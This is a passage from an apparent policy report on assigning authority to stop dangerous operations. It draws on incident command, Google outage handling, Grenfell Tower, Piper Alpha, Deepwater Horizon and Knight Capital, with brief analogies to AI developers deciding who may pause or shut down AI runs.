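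Such groups have trouble forming quickly. For *Searching for Unity*, Colella (2015) interviewed 75 experienced incident commanders in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which has more than 450 public safety agencies. Unified command teams there often formed on the spot, from agencies that did not normally work as one team. Legal authority and expertise helped determine who led them, but so did a strong personality. Colella recommended permanent teams that train together. This fits Hunziker and colleagues' finding that doctors who had to form a team during a cardiac arrest lost time.

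### The software version

Software companies borrowed the Incident Command System for handling outages. Google's *Managing Incidents* describes four roles: an incident commander who keeps track of the whole incident and assigns the work, an operations lead who runs the repair, a communications lead who keeps managers and customers informed, and a planner who handles longer-term matters such as arranging handovers. Only the operations team may change the computer system during the incident.

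Google uses an invented outage to illustrate why the person leading a response should not also do the repair. The data centres run by an engineer, Mary, are failing one after another. In the first version, she tries to fix the fault and lead the response at the same time. A co-worker changes the live system without telling her, and what remains of the service collapses. In the second version, Mary asks another engineer to take command as soon as the second alert arrives, and continues the repair herself. The resuscitation studies also favoured separating leadership from hands-on work.

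When handing over, Google also requires the outgoing commander to say outright that the other person is now in command, and to stay on the call until that person clearly accepts. There was confusion over the handover of command at Grenfell Tower.

Google's *Incident Response* includes two real cases that bear on shutdown. In May 2017 a developer on call for Google Home, a voice-controlled speaker, noticed that the devices were requesting a file every 30 minutes instead of once a day. He stopped the release of the new software, which had reached a quarter of users. His colleagues wrongly blamed a bug they already knew about, raised the limit on requests and resumed the release. It reached every device twelve days after he had stopped it, on a Saturday, and half of users' requests failed that weekend.

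One person, acting on his own authority, made the first decision to stop, and it was quick and correct. But nobody had declared an incident, so no commander was in place who could ask whether anyone had found the cause before the release resumed. An AI developer that names who may stop a run should also name who may restart it.

In the second case, an engineer in London received an alert at 6:41 a.m. Pacific time that customers in Europe could not create new computing clusters. She declared an incident 25 minutes later, which made her its commander, but she did not organise the response, and the first responders investigated separately. After more than two hours she handed command to a colleague in Seattle who knew the method better, and he assigned the roles at once. The responders found a plausible cause by 9:56 and ended the failure at 12:11.

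Google concluded in its review that returning all the affected software to an earlier version at 9:56 would have ended the failure by about 10:00. The responders spent over two more hours looking for an exact fix. Google recommends preparing such blunt measures in advance and using them before anyone fully understands the fault. Stopping an AI run is one such measure, and it loses more work when the run can't resume where it left off.

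### Does the system work?

Google says that managing incidents in this way shortened its average time to recovery, but it gives no figures and chose its own examples. Independent evidence is thin. In *Literature Review on Medical Incident Command*, Rimstad and Braut (2015) reviewed research on the commanders of ambulance and medical teams. They found no system or set of plans that was better than the others, and could not say which features were necessary or sufficient for managing an incident well. Researchers had no widely accepted way of measuring a commander's performance. In 2024 there was still no general agreement on which non-technical skills disaster responders need.

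Rimstad and Braut concluded that commanders need to be sure about their authority and responsibility, which supports naming people. They also concluded that neither plans nor guidance from above could make up for a commander's lack of competence and experience, which limits how much naming someone can achieve.

Seibel, an assistant fire chief in Kentucky, argues that nobody can fairly judge the system until responders understand it and use it properly. He thinks many do not, partly because much of the training is online, without a live instructor or classmates. An agency can comply by collecting certificates while its first responders are still unsure what to do in the first minutes of an incident. This is a fair objection to some of the criticism, but it also makes flaws in the system hard to prove, because its defenders can blame any failure on poor training.

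The system can also overload one person. Gwyer, in *Strategies to Improve the Effectiveness of Incident Commanders at Structure Fires*, studied his own fire department in Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, in about 2013. Its stations, staff and vehicles had doubled in 20 years and its emergencies had tripled, yet a single battalion chief still ran each shift of 48 people and commanded its fires. An ordinary house fire brought seven other crews, already more than the ideal five, and a commercial building fire brought eight. The chief also had to set up video cameras, track every firefighter's whereabouts and take calls from off-duty superiors asking what was happening.

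Within two years crews had sent two distress calls, one from firefighters lost in smoke on the eighth floor of a tower block. Gwyer recommended sending a second command officer to building fires and keeping distractions out of the command post. His proposal leaves the decision with one named individual and gives that person help with other tasks. A company could do the same for the person who decides on a shutdown by having someone else write the log and answer executives' messages.

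### Who was in command at Grenfell Tower

Grenfell Tower was a 24-storey block of flats in west London. Early on 14 June 2017 a fridge-freezer caught fire in a fourth-floor kitchen. The flames reached the combustible cladding on the outside of the building and climbed to the roof in less than 20 minutes, and 72 people died. The fire is a hard test for the idea of a named commander. London's fire service always had a commander with the authority to order an evacuation, but none of them did so until nearly an hour after the latest time the Inquiry considered acceptable.

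The decision concerned the advice to "stay put". Designers of British tower blocks expect each flat to contain a fire until firefighters can put it out, so residents of other flats are normally safer indoors than on a smoky staircase. Emergency operators gave this advice to residents who phoned from Grenfell Tower. Once fire and smoke were entering flats throughout the building, the advice kept people in danger.

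The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 1 Report* (2019) records who commanded the response to the fire and in what order. Fire officers' ranks rise from watch manager to station manager, group manager, and then the commissioner's deputies and assistants.

| Took command | Officer | Rank | Action on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:59 | Michael Dowden | Watch manager | None |
| 01:50 | Andrew Walton | Station manager | None |
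| 01:58 | Andrew O'Loughlin | Deputy assistant commissioner | None |
| 02:04, in error | Richard Welch | Group manager | None |
| 02:44 | Andrew Roe | Assistant commissioner | Withdrew it at 02:47 |

The Inquiry concluded that the commander could and should have decided to evacuate between 01:30 and 01:50. Its fire safety expert, Barbara Lane, said the "stay put" advice failed at 01:26, according to Inside Housing's *'Stay put' failed almost 90 minutes before Grenfell residents told to leave*. By 01:50, 168 of the 297 people in the building had got out by themselves. The staircase was largely free of smoke until about then, but conditions soon worsened. When Roe took over, it was too late for an organised evacuation, though about 36 people still escaped after he withdrew the advice and sent in more crews.

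The handovers of command went badly. Under the Brigade's policy, an assistant commissioner should have been in command once a fire needed 16 engines. Dowden had asked for 25 by 01:31 and was still in charge 19 minutes later. A station manager who outranked him arrived at 01:32 but left him in command. Dowden's briefing to Walton was short and did not cover evacuation, and Walton's briefing to O'Loughlin did not cover it either. Then Welch arrived and "relieved" an officer who had never been the commander. For seven minutes two men each believed they were in charge, though by luck they gave no contradictory orders. Google requires the incoming commander to confirm the handover with the current commander, which is meant to prevent this confusion.

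### Why nobody used the authority

Dowden had 14 years' experience and could see the fire climbing the building. He later told a review that he had "felt helpless" by about 01:27. But nobody had taught him to recognise when a tower block needed evacuating, or how to evacuate one. According to Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 54*, the Inquiry's chair, Sir Martin Moore-Bick, named this lack of training as the main reason Dowden did not act.

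Dividing the time to stop into its parts helps show where else the response failed. Detection was quick, since the flames were visible for miles. Recognition failed because, in the Inquiry's judgement, the early commanders could not conceive that fire protection had broken down throughout the building. Moore-Bick described the "stay put" advice as an article of faith in the Brigade, and thought the lack of an evacuation plan had discouraged commanders from considering evacuation at all.

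Escalation failed as well. By 01:50 the control room had taken about 20 calls from people trapped on many floors of the tower. At Lakanal House, a London fire in 2009 that killed six people, there had been four such calls in total. Knowing the number alone might have made Dowden think again. But he never spoke to the control room, and he had delegated these calls to another officer without arranging to hear back. Delegating reduced his workload, as the system intends, but it also left him without the information he most needed.

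O'Loughlin, who was far more senior, made a different mistake. He spent almost all of his 46 minutes in a command vehicle, dividing the site into sectors and assigning officers to them. He was completely surprised to learn at about 02:41 that 58 adults and 16 children were trapped. Moore-Bick accepted that the work on sectors and assignments may all have followed the Brigade's command policy, but judged that an elaborate structure was of little value unless it supported an informed strategy. At least one other officer on the ground thought at about 02:00 that the residents should leave, but O'Loughlin never discussed this with him.

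A committee might have brought out that opinion. It might equally have confirmed the mistake, since Walton thought evacuating the whole tower was practically impossible and Welch believed the fire was still on the outside. The more experienced officers around Dowden did not urge him to evacuate either. Their silence resembles the pluralistic ignorance of the bystander experiments, in which each person takes the others' calm as reassurance. Moore-Bick concluded from it instead that Dowden had met the Brigade's own standards and the standards were at fault. Both explanations can be true, and if the officers had all learned the same doctrine, forming a committee of them would not have helped much.

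People outside the chain of command at the tower were the first to drop the stay-put advice. At about 02:35 a senior officer in the control room, Joanne Smith, decided with Adrian Fenton, a deputy assistant commissioner, that operators should tell every caller to leave. Inside Housing's *Grenfell Inquiry day 24* reports that the volume of calls and the news that crews could not get above the 15th floor contributed to the decision. A senior officer also testified that television pictures had influenced him. Roe reached the same conclusion 12 minutes later without consulting them.

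This is evidence for letting more than one person stop a dangerous activity, provided each can see different information. A drawback is that the control room's instruction reached only people who phoned, and some operators did not realise that they had to tell callers firmly to get out. In an AI company, a security team that sees outside traffic and a research team that sees the experiment could each have the right to pause a run without first persuading the other.

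Ordering an evacuation would have been risky at any time, because there was only one staircase and no alarm or loudspeaker system to tell people to go. Unlike the participants in the bystander experiments, Dowden faced a real possibility that acting would kill someone. He did not have to weigh that danger against the danger of leaving residents in their flats, because the stay-put advice continued unless he intervened. This was the opposite of a default-stop rule. If the Brigade had set a trigger in advance, such as a number of calls from trapped residents on separate floors, keeping the advice in force after that point would also have required a decision.

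### How the Inquiry divided the blame

The Inquiry criticised Dowden by name. It found that he should have sought information from the control room and the crews inside, and should have ordered an evacuation by 01:50 at the latest. But it attributed these failures to inadequate training and found no lack of ability or commitment on his part. It judged O'Loughlin more harshly because he had taken over a fire that was plainly out of control and was senior enough to question the strategy.

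Most of the blame went to the London Fire Brigade. The Inquiry called its preparation for such a fire "gravely inadequate" and found that the shortcomings that night were mostly systemic. National guidance required contingency plans for evacuating tower blocks, but the Brigade had none for Grenfell Tower, and its database gave the wrong number of floors. The Brigade had reviewed its handling of emergency calls after the Lakanal House fire, yet its control room repeated the same mistakes.

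The Brigade's commissioner, Dany Cotton, told the Inquiry that even with hindsight she would change nothing about the Brigade's response, and Moore-Bick took this as a sign that the Brigade might not learn from the fire. In the London Fire Brigade's *Statement on the publication of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 1 report* (2019), she said that the building's failings had created "impossible conditions" for residents and emergency services. She announced her early retirement in December 2019, after bereaved families and survivors called for her to step down.

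The Fire Brigades Union, in *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 1 report published*, denied that a mass evacuation had been feasible. It argued that the Inquiry expected about 30 firefighters, without long-duration breathing apparatus, to rescue nearly 200 people flat by flat. Those numbers fit 01:30, when 30 firefighters were on the scene and about 185 people were still inside. Moore-Bick also doubted that there were enough crews for a safe evacuation at that time. By 01:50 there were 114 firefighters for the 129 people left, though only ten of them had long-duration apparatus. The union's objection is therefore strong for 01:30 and weaker for 01:50, though nobody can know how many people an order at 01:50 would have saved.

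The FBU also complained that firefighters had faced harsh criticism before those responsible for the building had faced serious questioning. The Inquiry reported first on the night of the fire, and its final report, on the root causes, came out nearly five years later, in 2024. In the meantime, the public could read, minute by minute, what a watch manager had failed to do, but the Inquiry had yet to explain how his employer and the people who refurbished the tower had put him in that position. The Inquiry took care to avoid scapegoating him, but a named commander's decisions leave a clear record, which makes them the easiest part of a disaster to investigate first.

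The Brigade has since changed how it prepares commanders. Fire Safety Matters' *LFB accepts Grenfell Inquiry recommendations* describes a later building fire where commanders quickly ordered full evacuations. They had the same authority as Dowden, but they also had new policies and the memory of Grenfell Tower, and one fire is not enough to tell which of these made the difference.

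## Piper Alpha and Deepwater Horizon: authority to stop an oil installation

Every British oil platform had a named commander long before the Piper Alpha fire of 1988, the industry's worst disaster. In 1965 the drilling rig Sea Gem collapsed in the North Sea, killing 13 people, and the inquiry recommended that each rig have a "master" whose authority nobody on board could question. A 1971 law turned this idea into the post of offshore installation manager, a registered person in charge of the whole installation. Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, had both an installation manager and a ship's captain, who was supposed to take over in an emergency.

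### The manager who gave no lead

Piper Alpha was an oil platform run by Occidental Petroleum, about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen. On the evening of 6 July 1988 the crew started a pump that was still under maintenance, and leaking gas exploded at about 22:00. A control room operator pressed the emergency stop, which halted production on the platform itself. But large gas pipelines connected Piper Alpha to other installations, and the fire heated them until they burst one by one. The times below come from the Loss Prevention Bulletin, a journal on industrial accidents.

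| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:00 | First explosion |
| 22:20 | The gas line from the Tartan platform bursts |
| 22:50 | A second gas line bursts |
| 23:20 | The gas line to the Claymore platform bursts, as the structure begins to collapse |

The installation manager had the radio operators send a distress call, but he never ordered an evacuation. Under the emergency procedure, the men were supposed to go to the lifeboats, but fire and smoke blocked the way. Many gathered in the accommodation block under the helicopter deck and waited for instructions, but they never received any. Smoke kept the helicopters from landing. The four-storey block eventually slid into the sea with at least 81 men inside, none of whom survived.

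The disaster killed 167 people, and 61 survived. Rae, one of the survivors, writes in *Steve Rae* that those who lived followed their instincts, made their own decisions and disregarded their emergency training, and that many were also lucky. Survivors can't tell us how many others left the block on their own initiative and died anyway. Still, staying inside was fatal, and a manager who told people to find any way down to the water would probably have saved some of those who stayed.

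Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reached a similar view. Reliable Plant's *Managers' competence is key to containing damage during a crisis* summarises his report as finding that the manager was overwhelmed and lacked proper training, and that his inaction and the collapse of command that followed increased the death toll.

Piper Alpha's manager, the named decider, was a single point of failure even though he was on the platform, awake and among his crew. The earlier worked example has a deputy take over when the decider can't be reached, but that rule would have given a deputy here no clear moment to act. Relieving a superior who is present but passive requires far more nerve than taking over when he misses a call. A succession rule that covers this case needs a trigger that other people can observe, such as no decision within a set number of minutes.

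*Practical Emergency Management* (Larken, 1995) describes how such failures develop. Larken, a retired rear admiral, trained the managers of oil, gas and nuclear sites to command in emergencies. He reports that under stress some people deny the problem or busy themselves with trivia, while others freeze. In exercises, he repeatedly saw installation managers drift back into the details of damage control and headcounts, because running the plant was what they knew. His company sold this training, so he had an interest in showing that managers needed it, but O'Loughlin made much the same mistake at Grenfell Tower.

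There had been earlier chances to prevent the fire, in decisions that nobody treated as an emergency. At a workshop of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, Rae recalled that he sometimes went to the control room for a signature and found nobody there. He would wait for an operator to come back, and he never raised the matter. He also said that Occidental normally shut the platform for three to six weeks in summer to do major maintenance, but in 1988 it kept producing through the work because demand and cash flow were too high to stop. If he is right, the most important shutdown would have been the planned one that the company decided to skip.

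### The platforms that kept producing

The Claymore and Tartan platforms, the first also run by Occidental and the second owned by another company, sent their oil ashore through pipelines connected to Piper Alpha's. After Piper Alpha stopped producing, pressure from the other two platforms pushed oil back through its broken pipework and into the fire. Both were still producing when the Tartan gas line burst, 20 minutes after the first explosion, though people on them could see Piper Alpha burning.

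Claymore and Tartan each had an installation manager who was legally in charge of his platform. Claymore's manager kept producing because he did not have permission to stop from Occidental's control centre ashore. Tartan's manager had instructions from his superior to continue. Restarting after a full stop would have taken days and cost a great deal, so stopping seemed like a decision for head office.

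This failure differed from the one on Piper Alpha. Both managers were functioning normally, and naming them should have removed the need to escalate, since the person who saw the fire could also have stopped the oil. They sought approval from their superiors anyway. It is uncertain how many lives a faster stop would have saved, because the gas already in the pipelines was under high pressure and would have escaped anyway. But stopping the oil would have deprived the fire of some of its fuel while the pipelines were still intact.

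These managers evidently needed more than a job title to know that they could stop first and explain afterwards. An operator can put that authority in writing. The same problem could arise at a cloud company that hosts another firm's AI agent. If the duty manager sees the agent doing damage elsewhere, and stopping it would break a contract, she may be entitled to act but still spend the critical minutes phoning a lawyer.

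### Two people in charge of one rig

Deepwater Horizon was a floating rig that Transocean owned and operated. In April 2010 it was drilling the Macondo well for BP, about 40 miles off Louisiana. Computer-controlled thrusters held it in position. Its emergency disconnect system was designed to seal the well and release the rig so that it could move away.

According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011), the installation manager was in charge while the Deepwater Horizon was connected to a well. The master, or captain, was in charge when it was travelling and in any emergency. The operations manual allowed only one person to be in charge at a time. It let the two men hand over command verbally and required them to announce the change over the loudspeakers whenever possible.

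This arrangement was possible because the Marshall Islands, where the rig was registered, had mistakenly listed it as an ordinary self-propelled unit instead of one that holds its position with thrusters. It later called this a "clerical error". A US-registered rig of the same kind could not have divided command in this way. Captain Hung Nguyen, who chaired the investigation, counted BP's representative on board as a third centre of power. gCaptain, a maritime news site, quotes him calling the operation "a three legged stool".

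At about 21:50 on 20 April, the crew reported that the well had blown out. Two explosions followed within moments, and the second cut the rig's electrical power. The master was on the bridge, where he had been showing visiting BP and Transocean executives around. The installation manager was in his cabin.

Shortly afterwards, the supervisor responsible for the equipment on the seabed reached the bridge and told the master he was disconnecting. The master told him to calm down and said they were not disconnecting. The supervisor went to the control panel anyway, where BP's representative told him to "hit the button", and he did. The panel seemed to show the disconnect sequence running normally, but the signal never left the panel because there was no hydraulic power.

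About five minutes later the installation manager arrived. The master asked him for permission to disconnect and received it. He then gave the order to the supervisor, who replied, "I already hit it."

The rig's rules had put the master in charge when the emergency began, and he had overriding authority on safety. The Coast Guard concluded that he did not know he could order the disconnect himself. Like the managers of Claymore and Tartan, he thought he needed permission, but a colleague who could plausibly have given it was standing in front of him. Neither man announced who was in command. The Coast Guard could not establish whether the cause was indecision, poor training or the missing handover.

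### What the five minutes cost

The confusion probably made little difference by that point. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2016) reports that the crew had already closed the blowout preventer, the stack of valves on top of the well, by hand. Oil and gas that had already flowed past it kept gushing onto the rig. The explosion probably triggered an automatic system meant to cut the drill pipe and seal the well, but that failed too. The supervisor had tried to disconnect before the master changed his mind, but the attempt failed.

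The Coast Guard nonetheless suggests that dual command may have delayed the disconnect and so made the explosion, fire and deaths more likely. The argument on the bridge doesn't support this, because in the Coast Guard's own sequence of events it came after both explosions. The report argues more convincingly that dual command left the master less aware of threats to his vessel in the hours before the explosions.

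In those hours people misread the evidence. The crew tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well would hold back the oil and gas, and the first test gave unclear results. Shortly before 20:00 Transocean's crew and BP's representative agreed that a second test had succeeded. The two companies had different interests but made the same mistake, as the physicians in the simulator had. From about 21:00 the drillers saw abnormal pressures, but nearly an hour passed before anyone reported a blowout. A clearer chain of command would not have helped, because the people involved thought the well was safe.

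The engines may have ignited the second explosion, and the officer monitoring the rig's position could have shut them down when the gas alarms sounded. She didn't, because nobody had trained her to and she knew of no procedure that required it. She also didn't warn the engine control room when someone there called to ask what was happening. The right choice was not obvious, because without engines the rig might have drifted and damaged its connection to the well. Someone needed to weigh those dangers in advance, but Transocean had left that to whoever was on watch.

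An automatic shutdown would have removed her need to decide, but the designers had not connected the gas detectors to the engines' emergency stop. Elsewhere on the rig, the crew had disabled automatic protections. They had silenced some gas alarms so that false ones would not wake people, and had bypassed a system that cut power to a control panel when gas might get in. The chief electrician had heard that this bypass had been in place for five years and that the whole fleet ran the same way. When BP's auditors inspected the rig in September 2009, no single person could account for which alarms were overridden or why.

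Default-stop rules can erode in this way because each false alarm burdens the people on duty, while leaving the system on helps only in a rare disaster. The remedy is to name someone who must approve each override and set its end date. That is a much smaller job than deciding on a shutdown, and a person can do it during office hours.

### What the regulators changed

Lord Cullen made 106 recommendations after Piper Alpha, and the UK government accepted all of them. He did not propose replacing the installation manager with a committee. Larken quotes his view that the post demands "a level of command ability" that ordinary management jobs do not. Cullen wanted operators to select managers with this in mind, and to make managers and their deputies regularly practise emergency decisions, including the decision to evacuate.

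From 1993, new regulations required each operator to set out in a "safety case" how it controlled the major hazards on its platform. Rules of 1995 on fire, explosion and emergency response required a command structure of competent people that could last, as far as practicable, throughout an emergency. This made succession part of the plan, which addressed the weakness that Piper Alpha had exposed. Separate rules kept a competent manager in charge of each installation and let that manager restrain people or send them ashore when safety required it.

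The US Coast Guard recommended that every drilling rig in American waters have a clearly designated person in charge, in normal operation and in emergencies. In 2013 the offshore safety regulator required operators to identify the person with ultimate authority on each facility, and to make sure everyone knew when that authority passed to someone else. The same rule gave all personnel stop-work authority, which let them stop work that created an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal.

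Under the American rule, stop-work authority lets the person who sees a hazard act immediately, while ultimate authority determines who decides when people disagree or when several tasks have to stop in a particular order.

### Do the rules work?

No fire on a British platform since Piper Alpha in 1988 has killed nearly as many people. But disasters of that size are so rare that their absence for several decades proves little. The reforms also brought valves to isolate the pipelines and better shelters for the crew, so nobody can say how much better-prepared managers helped. Larken reported that British installations were recording about 100 gas releases a year in the mid-1990s, and that roughly a tenth were as large as the leak that started the Piper Alpha fire. That would mean about ten leaks a year could have led to a disaster but didn't. Comparing how long managers took to respond to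 those leaks would be a better test of their preparation than counting disasters.

After Piper Alpha, the UK's Health and Safety Executive paid the psychologist Rhona Flin to study how companies chose and prepared installation managers. According to a summary published by FABIG, an industry group on fire and explosion hazards, the project surveyed 38 companies in the British sector and nine in the Norwegian, and interviewed 16 managers who had handled a real emergency. In Newswise's *Oil platform managers competence is key to containing damage during crises*, Flin says that companies hire managers to run an installation and meet production schedules, and that the managers accept crisis command as a minor part of the job. Being good at the routine work doesn't show that someone can handle a crisis, so she recommends assessment and training.

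Her point applies to any organisation that gives the shutdown decision to an existing senior manager. The head of research is a convenient choice because he already has the authority and understands the systems, but he is also responsible for keeping the research on schedule and may never have practised a shutdown.

### The right that nobody used

Transocean gave Deepwater Horizon's crew stop-work authority before the law required it. Its "Time Out for Safety" policy obliged every employee to interrupt an operation to prevent an accident. The rig had leaking thruster seals, watertight doors that didn't work and a blowout preventer years overdue for inspection. Yet the Coast Guard found that before 20 April no crew member had called a time out or reported unsafe conditions to any government agency.

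One possible reason is fear of reprisal. In March 2010, weeks before the explosion, the inspection company Lloyd's Register surveyed staff at Transocean's offices and on its vessels. Of the respondents, 43.6% said they feared reprisal if an incident or near miss occurred, and nearly 40% thought Transocean's investigations served to assign blame. The Coast Guard thought such a workforce was unlikely to raise safety concerns, especially when an unscheduled stop was expensive.

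The survey question was about reprisals after an incident, though, not reprisals for stopping work. Someone who expects blame for accidents might be more willing to halt a dangerous job, as well as more inclined to hide a near miss. The crew may also have failed to recognise the combined risk of the defects, since Transocean had given the rig's managers no tool for assessing it. All 126 people on board had the same right to stop work, so the volunteer's dilemma may have applied too.

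The Coast Guard suggested requiring people to report safety violations, where the existing rule only allowed them to. A requirement would give a worried worker some protection, because she could tell her supervisor that she had no choice. It would not help with hazards that nobody recognises, and it could overwhelm inspectors with trivial reports.

An outside body that can stop an installation is a further safeguard when the people on board do not act. The Health and Safety Executive used that power on Claymore, one of the platforms that had kept producing during the Piper Alpha fire in 1988. Energy Voice reports that, under a later operator, Talisman, the platform had five serious leaks in eight weeks in May and June, and that the regulator issued a notice halting production in August.

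## Knight Capital, 2012: a faulty trading program that nobody was assigned to stop

Knight Capital was a brokerage in Jersey City, New Jersey, that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, one of its programs began making trades that no customer had asked for and continued for about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million. *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital* (Rexrode, 2012) reports that the company's own shares fell by 75% in two days.

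The managers of Claymore and Tartan hesitated partly because restarting an oil platform takes days. A trading firm can usually stop far more easily. Executives typically have a simple command that halts trading at once, as market insiders told Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced for *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown?*

The fullest account of that morning is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no court tested the evidence.

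### One server out of eight

Knight's order router, a program called SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges as shares became available. Knight stopped using one SMARS function, Power Peg, in 2003 but left it on its servers. Power Peg used a counter to stop sending small orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg could still run, but it would keep sending orders after the customer's order was filled.

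In the summer of 2012 Knight wrote new code to join a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, which was due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, but it reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, and a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

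When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg. Over the next 45 minutes, Power Peg responded to 212 customer orders by sending out millions more, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering 397 million shares. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy back. Knight first estimated its loss at $440 million, but WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results* gives a final cost of $461.1 million.

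### The 97 emails

Some customers had placed orders for trading before the market opened, and from about 8:01 a.m. these orders caused an internal system to send automated emails that mentioned SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 of these emails to a group of Knight staff before 9:30, and nobody acted on them.

According to the SEC, Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived. That is a simpler explanation for the lack of response than the bystander effect, although people in the email experiments did reply less often when they could see many other recipients. Someone who never reads a message can't decide to leave it to a colleague. The SEC did not report how many people were in the group, what their jobs were or whether any of them opened an email that morning, so it is unclear whether sharing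 the messages made each person less likely to read them.

Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier, so anyone who opened one of the emails might have thought "Power Peg disabled" described the normal state. But the emails named the function that was about to fail, and staff didn't use them to find the fault after the market opened either. The SEC concluded that making these messages part of Knight's system monitoring could have prevented the incident. Sending them to one named person might also have helped, but only if that person's job included reading them.

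### Fixing the fault while trading went on

The timeline below combines the SEC's findings with press reports from that month.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:01 | The first "Power Peg disabled" email goes out |
| 9:30 | The market opens, and senior staff see large positions building up |
| About 9:35 | Exchange officials phone Knight |
| 9:58 | Trading volume on the exchange peaks at six times its recent average |
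| About 10:15 | Knight's orders stop |

Silver-Greenberg and colleagues report that Knight employees and exchange officials sent alarmed messages to the firm's managers within minutes of the market opening. Exchange officials then had to call several times, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012), and Knight's traders and supervisors struggled to find the source of the problem.

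Knight's staff could not quickly tell where the unwanted shares came from, because they were piling up in an account that also held leftover positions from other systems. The monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy. It also didn't show each account's limits, so staff had to know a limit by heart to see that Knight had passed it.

Knight relied mainly on its technology team, which tried to find and repair the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders then switched on Power Peg on those servers too, which made the problem worse.

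Removing a recent change is a standard first response, and it would have shortened Google's cluster outage by about two hours, but at Knight the earlier version contained the fault. Restoring old software is safe only if someone has tested it, whereas disconnecting SMARS from the market would have stopped the orders whatever the cause. An AI developer whose agent misbehaves after an update faces the same choice between restoring the previous version, which leaves an agent running, and shutting the agent down.

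It is unclear who stopped the trading. *Trying to Be Nimble, Knight Capital Stumbles* (2012), a newspaper report from that week, says the exchange shut Knight off about 45 minutes after the trouble began. The SEC wrote only that Knight stopped sending orders. The exchange had traced the problem to Knight within minutes, but it had limited authority to act. Most of its safeguards responded to wild price swings, whereas Knight's fault first showed up as heavy volume, and the halts for individual stocks did not apply in the first 15 minutes of trading.

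### What the SEC found missing

Knight had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident. The SEC thought Knight's technology staff needed "clear guidance" on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The lack of guidance does not show that nobody had the authority to disconnect it. A senior manager may have had that authority and hesitated, or may have given an order that staff could not carry out quickly. Employees were asking that week where the "off" switch was.

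The SEC also did not examine whether trading would have stopped sooner if Knight had named someone to decide when to stop it. The SEC was enforcing a rule that requires brokers to have controls and procedures for managing the risks of their market access. Its investigators were therefore likely to find missing controls, and they were not looking for the lack of a named decision-maker.

Knight did have named people who were responsible for its controls. The rule required the chief executive to certify every year that the controls complied with it. Thomas Joyce signed the certificate in March 2012, after eight senior employees had signed supporting statements, and all nine believed that Knight complied. Joyce didn't notice that he had certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The reviews behind the certificate had never covered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

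These signatures made people accountable but gave nobody the information or the means to stop a faulty program. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight paid a $12 million penalty. Knight needed a $400 million rescue to survive, and Joyce left in July 2013, two days after the firm merged with another trading firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight brokerage exec leaves a year after trading meltdown* (2013).

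### What a limit or a person could have saved

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but it had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Elsewhere, one trading group had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a set level. In October 2011, after another system had lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on test data, Knight changed that system to stop quoting prices after a trade, but it did not ask whether other systems needed similar protection.

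The table gives a rough estimate of how much an automatic limit could have saved. The unwanted positions, bought and sold, totaled about $6.65 billion after 45 minutes, so they grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. The table assumes that they grew steadily and that the loss was proportional to their size.

| What stops the trading | Time until the stop | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic limit of $2 million | 1 second | $0.1 million |
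| Automatic limit of $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| A person, five minutes after the exchange's call | 10 minutes | $102 million |
| A pause after 30 minutes, the deadline OpenAI now uses | 30 minutes | $307 million |
| What happened | 45 minutes | $460 million |

In reality the trading built up gradually. Volume across the exchange was only 12% above its recent average in the first minute, so the limits would have taken longer to trigger, and early stops would probably have cost less than the table shows. The $2 million limit may have been too low for an automatic stop, because the account collected leftover positions from several systems. Even a limit 50 times higher would have stopped the trading sooner than any human decision.

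The missing limit therefore best explains the size of the loss. The poor alerts explain why Knight missed its best chance to avoid the loss entirely, since staff had almost an hour and a half to act before the market opened. The lack of an assigned owner is the least certain of the three explanations, but it fits the 40 minutes between the exchange's first call and the end of the trading. A manager with clear authority to disconnect SMARS could have done so without knowing the cause, as long as they knew the firm was buying shares it did not want. On the table's assumptions, that manager could have saved about $360 million.

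### Disagreement over kill switches

Regulators and traders debated automatic stops that autumn. At a Senate hearing, Chris Concannon of the trading firm Virtu Financial argued that each firm's own limits should be the main defence, with a kill switch at the exchange as a backup (Senate Banking Committee, *Computerized Trading*, 2013). He thought an exchange switch would have "severely limited" the damage at Knight. He also wanted each exchange to send firms a live copy of their trades. With that, Knight's staff would not have had to rely only on their own lagging screen.

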